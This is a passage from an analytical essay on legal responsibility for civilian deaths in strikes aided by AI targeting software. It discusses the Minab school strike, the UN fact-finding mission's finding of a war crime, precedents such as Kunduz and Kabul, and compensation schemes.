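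Suppliers have strong legal protection in the United States. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, relatives of the passengers sued the government and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis system. A federal appeals court dismissed both sets of claims in 1992, ruling that the government's exemption for combat activities also protected the companies. A claim against the maker of advisory software would face the same obstacle, and the company could also argue that a person approved the target. Palantir could add that it is not responsible for the data in Maven, a position it already holds. The government could still sue a supplier for breach of contract, but it has little reason to if the software met the specification.

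### What a commander could reasonably have known

In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of one charge, the devastation of northern Norway. He had ordered it because he expected a Soviet advance that never came. The judges judged his decision by how the situation had appeared to him at the time. Lawyers still apply this principle, though they also expect commanders to make reasonable use of the information available.

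The principle protects commanders from being judged in hindsight. Intelligence is always incomplete, the enemy tries to mislead, and after a strike the one clue that mattered is easy to pick out of thousands. But it also means an outsider can't judge a strike from its result alone. Trumbull (2026) argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that this body of law is poorly suited to provide the clarity the public wants immediately after an attack that kills civilians.

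As Orenstein explains, the United States accepts that an attack was lawful if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed the target was lawful. A sincere but careless belief does not make the attack lawful, though it may reduce the attacker's guilt.

Whether it is reasonable to trust a model depends on what the user has learned about it. A commander has good grounds for trust if testers recently tried the model on similar targets and found few errors, but weak grounds if she has only heard that it is impressive. Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Their reliance on it would be more excusable if a trainer had told them it did this than if the manual had warned them that it didn't.

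Even an unreasonable mistake is often not a crime. The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and a mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked them. A reviewer who trusted a model far too much still believed the target was lawful. Automation bias can therefore help the accused, because the more he trusted the model, the harder it is to prove that he meant to attack civilians.

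### When reliance becomes reckless

Some courts accept recklessness in place of intent. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over the siege of Sarajevo. Its judges held that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts "wilfully", but that negligence is not enough. Judges at the International Criminal Court have generally read the Rome Statute as excluding recklessness, so a reckless attack that the tribunal could have punished may not be a crime there.

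A reckless person knows of a substantial and unjustified risk and goes ahead anyway, whereas a negligent person fails to notice a risk he should have noticed. A measured error rate can turn negligence into recklessness, because it shows that the person knew of the risk.

Suppose staff have sampled a model's list and found 10% of the names wrong. An officer who knows this approves 100 names without further checks. She can truthfully say that each name is probably correct. But if the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are correct is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 38,000. She is then practically certain to have approved an attack on at least one person who is not a member of the armed group, although she does not know who.

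Guilt depends on whether the risk was justified, as well as on whether some error was nearly certain. A very careful staff that errs in 1% of cases and attacks 1,000 targets has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of making no mistake, so if near-certainty of some error were enough for guilt, every large air campaign would be criminal. Whether the risk was justified depends on what a better check would have required.

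In the officer's case, suppose a thirty-minute check catches half of the errors. Checking 100 names takes 50 hours and prevents about five wrongful attacks, so preventing each one takes about ten hours of an analyst's time. Skipping the check is very hard to justify if the people on the list are not about to attack anyone. It may be justifiable if they are loading rockets, because people could be killed during a half-hour delay.

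The intelligence officers' testimony about Lavender, if it is accurate, fits this description closely. They said that staff had measured a 10% error rate in a sample, dropped the fuller check and attacked junior members at home. A prosecutor would still have to identify who knew the error rate and who ordered staff to drop the check. The Israeli military denies that its rules allowed them to do so.

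This test puts a commander who orders an audit of the model at a disadvantage, because the audit creates evidence of what he knew, while a commander who never measures the model can plead ignorance. Criminal courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but they need proof that the person avoided finding out. The duty of precaution deals with this problem better, because a state can break it even if nobody was aware of the risk.

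### When a missing check breaks the duty of precaution

Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target. Voss (2025), in *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL*, links the quality of intelligence analysis to an attacker's duties to verify the target, judge proportionality and take effective precautions. A faulty record can therefore undermine all three, as it apparently did at Minab.

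According to Orenstein, feasible verification requires at least reasonably current target data. He finds Minab hard to reconcile with that standard because the building could not move, the United States could observe the area, and unclassified satellite images showed the school. Human Rights Watch likewise concluded in *Iran* (2026), from the reported use of outdated intelligence, that the United States had failed to take all feasible precautions.

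The planners had more than 1,000 targets to assess within days, which excuses them for not checking every site thoroughly. They should still have started with fixed sites that had old records and stood near homes. Sorting the list by the date of the last check would have taken minutes, if the database recorded that date.

New software can also raise the standard. If a program can compare a whole target list with recent images overnight, it makes a once impractical check feasible. Central Command has reportedly added such functions to Maven since the strike. A staff that has them but does not use them will find it harder to defend a mistake than the staff of February 2026.

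### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold someone responsible for a machine if they can predict and control what it does. A learning machine changes its behaviour through experience, so at some point neither its maker nor its operator can predict it well enough to deserve the blame.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose such a weapon decides for itself to kill soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers could not foresee that choice and may have warned the buyer about the risk. The commander did not make the choice, and punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be answerable for each death, so he concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

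*Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, gives the legal argument that a machine has no guilty mind, so criminal law cannot deter it. The entry also gives the usual reply that a person decided to use the weapon and is a better candidate for blame than a tool. That reply is weakest when the machine does something its user could not have expected.

A system that only advises does not fit Sparrow's example, because a person must accept its output before anyone is killed. The commander who orders the strike makes the final choice and could have chosen otherwise. She therefore meets Matthias's condition of control, at least formally.

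His other condition, knowledge, is harder to satisfy. At Minab, the analyst who noticed the changes had no authority over the strike, and the commanders who had it never received the analyst's remarks. No one person is known to have had both knowledge and control. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of "many hands" in 1980, and it arises in any large bureaucracy. A model can make it worse by adding developers, trainers and data suppliers to the people who each know a little.

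State responsibility gives victims someone to claim against, but it does not require any particular person to explain or change what they did. If everyone acted reasonably on misleading evidence, nobody may be to blame. But often somebody made a blameworthy choice earlier, such as deciding that old records needed no review or that a twenty-second check was sufficient. An inquiry that examines only the last approval would miss that person.

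Woodcock and Dorsey describe Minab as an example of a structural condition, in which fast systems turn outdated intelligence into operational decisions, rather than an exceptional failure. This is a good reason to examine the people who designed and funded the process, but not to excuse everyone, because officials also made the decisions that created the structure.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has the opposite worry, that blame will fall on the nearest person even if that person had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared human operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Her cases included the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, much of the blame fell on operators or pilots who had been struggling with confusing automated systems.

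Advisory systems can easily produce such scapegoats. They are designed to have a person approve each decision, so there is always someone to name. Early US findings on Minab reportedly attributed the misidentification to human error, not to the technology. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* questions this separation, because targeting systems shape how people process intelligence and make decisions. Even if Elish is right, the person who approved a target may still be to blame. A reviewer who had an hour and a contradictory report deserves more blame than one who had twenty seconds and a summary that showed no problems.

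### The UN mission's finding on Minab

On 17 September 2026 the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran published its conclusion that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. The Human Rights Council set up the mission in 2022. Its chair, Sara Hossain, told the council that the mission had interviewed 73 witnesses, studied satellite images and video, and examined 75 documents from the Iranian government (UN Geneva, *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran*, 2026). These figures cover the whole report, much of which concerns Iran's own killing of protesters. The investigators could not enter Iran, and Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, reports that they wrote to Washington three times and got no reply.

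The mission first concluded that the missiles had hit the building they were aimed at. *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press report carried by Gulf News, reports that the mission ruled out a stray missile and accidental damage from an attack on the neighbouring compound. The mission also found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

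The mission wrote that the failure to update the databases and verify the target "went beyond mere negligence", because the United States had been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article for the campaigning site Antiwar.com, quotes the mission's conclusion that the United States "acted wilfully", with recklessness as the mental element. This standard comes from the Galić case and is less strict than the ICC's.

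The mission cited public statements by the president and the defence secretary as evidence of the US government's attitude. Common Dreams' *UN Experts Say US War Crimes Likely in Iran School, Sports Complex* reports that Pete Hegseth had promised to drop "stupid rules of engagement".

The finding of awareness is the step most open to challenge. Hegseth's remarks suggest that leaders gave civilian protection a low priority, but not that anyone knew the Minab record might be wrong. Officials reportedly bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence, and those warnings would be better evidence, especially if investigators could establish who received them. The mission also attributed awareness to "the US" as a whole, but a criminal court could not convict either an analyst or an officer by combining what the analyst knew with what the officer ordered.

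The name of the crime, "launching an indiscriminate attack", is also hard to apply to Minab. The term usually describes an attack that is not aimed at a specific military objective, or one whose weapons or effects the attacker cannot direct or limit. By the mission's own account, accurate missiles hit the building that planners had chosen. Many lawyers would call this an attack on a civilian object and then ask whether the attackers knew what the building was, though one can argue that the attack was indiscriminate because a school is not a military objective.

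Other lawyers also found the reasoning incomplete. A 2026 Opinio Juris article is titled *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis*, and Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

News reports also disagree about what planners thought was there. Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), a Reuters report, relays the mission's account that the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials who described the Pentagon's inquiry pointed instead to an old record that listed a naval building. Both could be true if someone reported a commander at an address that the database already classified as military. Investigators would then have to explain failures in checking both the building and the report.

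The finding is not legally binding, and "reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a criminal conviction. The evidence could support later proceedings, but the mission cannot start a prosecution.

The US government responded by criticising the Human Rights Council, which had appointed the mission. A White House spokesperson said the council had spouted "unserious nonsense for decades" and that only Iran had committed war crimes, according to Gulf News. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility and noted that the United States had withdrawn from the council. As reported, neither statement disputed any specific evidence.

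US officials had earlier denied intent. President Trump said in June that "nobody" had intentionally attacked a girls' school, and Lawfare quotes other officials who said the United States would not "deliberately target" a school or civilians. These denials may well be true, but they do not rebut an accusation of recklessness, because an attacker can be reckless without intending the harm.

### Why Orenstein reached a different conclusion

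In March, six months before the mission published its report, Orenstein agreed that the strike appeared to break international law but thought that calling it a war crime would be difficult. He applied the Rome Statute, which makes it a crime to attack civilian objects "intentionally". An error from an old database entry falls well short of that if nobody in the targeting chain knew the building was a school.

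His disagreement with the mission is therefore mainly about which mental standard applies. He also assumed that no one in the targeting chain had known about the school, but he wrote before the reports about the analyst's remarks and the general warnings appeared. Still, no commander is known to have learned about this particular building from the remarks or the warnings, and he thought that kind of evidence would be necessary.

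Orenstein considers military discipline the more realistic route. Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US armed forces, makes dereliction of duty an offence. Prosecutors must prove that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it, but they do not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school.

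Connecting the failure to a person is difficult. According to Orenstein, the article covers only people in uniform, which would exclude civilian analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency and most of Palantir's employees. Such offences generally have a five-year time limit, so a court martial would probably come too late for anything an analyst failed to do in 2019. It could still examine the officers who reviewed the target in 2026, but they could point out in their defence that vetting was optional and that no rule required them to consult the civilian harm team.

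Orenstein argues that the United States must investigate, whatever the outcome. The Pentagon's own manual and instructions require it to examine credible allegations, even if no violation has been proven. Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

### Kunduz and Kabul

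On 3 October 2015, a US gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew meant to attack a government building about 400 metres away that the Taliban had seized. According to US Central Command's investigation, the aircraft had left early without a no-strike list on board. When its targeting system pointed to an empty field, the crew chose the nearest large building that resembled the description of the target.

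Central Command published a redacted report of more than 3,000 pages in April 2016. It found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but that this was not a war crime because nobody had intended to attack a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures such as reprimands and removal from command, but charged no one with a crime. The charity asked for an inquiry by an independent international commission, but the United States did not give the necessary consent.

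On 29 August 2021, a drone crew and its headquarters followed a white car around Kabul for about eight hours, believing that the driver was preparing an attack for Islamic State. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. A missile from the drone killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. General Mark Milley at first called it a "righteous strike", and the Pentagon admitted the mistake only after journalists had investigated.

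The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, found execution errors, confirmation bias and poor communication, but no violation of the law. He called the strike an "honest mistake". In December 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted two senior commanders' recommendation to punish nobody.

The difference between having 16 people disciplined and none is better explained by whether staff followed procedure than by how many people died, since even one avoidable death can justify a reprimand. The Kunduz crew and their superiors had departed from established procedure, whereas Said thought the staff in Kabul had generally followed theirs but interpreted their evidence wrongly. Two cases can't prove a pattern, but if this explanation is right, staff may not be disciplined for wrongly accepting an advisory model's score. A force that lets them accept a score after a brief check has made that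 check part of the procedure, so staff who follow it will have broken no rule, however many civilians are on the list.

The two cases also give only limited support to Elish's prediction. After Kunduz, discipline reached well above the gunship's crew, and after Kabul nobody was punished. Officials did not blame a model in either case, so the cases don't show whether investigators would treat an operator more harshly if a machine had given the advice. They do suggest that victims have at least as much reason to fear that nobody will be held accountable as that a scapegoat will be blamed.

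### Naming the responsible people in advance

One way to prevent both outcomes is to assign each part of the judgement to a named person before the strike. The table applies this idea to the Minab target. The last column is a suggestion about who could have held each role, not a finding about who was at fault.

| Owner of | What the owner would certify | Possible owner for Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Data | When someone last checked the record, and against which source | An official at the Defense Intelligence Agency |
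| Threshold | How much evidence a site needs to go on the list, and the expected share of errors | The officer who set the standard for the first day's targets |
| Model | Which uses testers have tried, and which checks the software does not perform | An official in the Pentagon's Maven office |
| Approval | Which source independent of the nomination the approver consulted | The commander who approved the strike |

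Requiring an official to sign that the Minab record is current is mainly useful before anything goes wrong, because it gives the official a reason to look at a recent picture or refuse to sign. If the official signs without looking, a prosecutor can use the document to prove that the duty existed and that the official knew about it, which are two of the three elements of dereliction. The owner of the model would also have had to tell users that Maven did not flag outdated intelligence.

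A signature can make a scapegoat of a signer who has no real power. The Defense Intelligence Agency official might be responsible for tens of thousands of records but have staff to check only a few hundred. Each owner therefore needs the authority to withhold a target and a way to record that a superior refused to provide the people or time for a check. Responsibility for the mistake would then pass to the superior.

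Some failures also occur between people's areas of responsibility. At Minab, the owners of the analyst's tool and the targeting database could each have claimed that their own system worked, so someone would also have to be responsible for the connection between them. The approving commander should remain responsible for the whole decision, because even if all four certificates are accurate, she still has a duty to notice when they contradict each other.

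### Compensation without proof of fault

Victims may need money long before anyone establishes fault, which often never happens. The United States sometimes makes condolence payments, which are not an admission of legal liability. After Kunduz it paid $6,000 for each death and $3,000 for each injury. In 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians who died on Flight 655, or about $249,000 per death. For the 156 people on the Minab prosecutor's list, payments would total $936,000 at the Kunduz rate and about $39 million at the Flight 655 rate, without adjusting for inflation.

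These amounts depend heavily on politics, because the payments are voluntary. Rebecca Crootof, the legal scholar who blamed the Pentagon's process for the Minab strike, has proposed making them mandatory. In 2016 she suggested "war torts", under which states would pay for serious violations of the law caused by autonomous weapons, even if no individual was guilty of a crime. In 2022 she extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful and unlawful acts of war.

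The later version suits advisory systems better because a family would not need to know whether a model had proposed the target, which is often impossible to find out without an audit trail. They would still have to prove which state carried out the attack and that it injured or killed a civilian. A bystander such as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi would qualify even if the car beside him was a lawful target.

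Governments have reasons to resist paying compensation. The cost in a large war could be enormous, an enemy might organise false claims, and a state that has to pay for every death it acknowledges has a motive to acknowledge fewer. A fund that made small payments quickly and larger ones after an independent body had checked the claim would reduce both the cost and the problem of false claims. Preventing states from undercounting deaths would require someone outside the armed forces to decide which deaths count.

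Payments could also become a routine expense that changes nothing. In 2019 Congress authorised up to $3 million a year for condolence payments, so compensating the Minab families at the Flight 655 rate would use about 13 years of that budget. If the money came from the budget of the command that carried out the strike, its leaders would have a financial reason to prevent the next mistake. But they would also have a reason to dispute claims, so a separate office should decide who gets paid. Families should be able to accept a payment without giving up their claim to an investigation, because they would still not know why someone had classified a school as a naval building.
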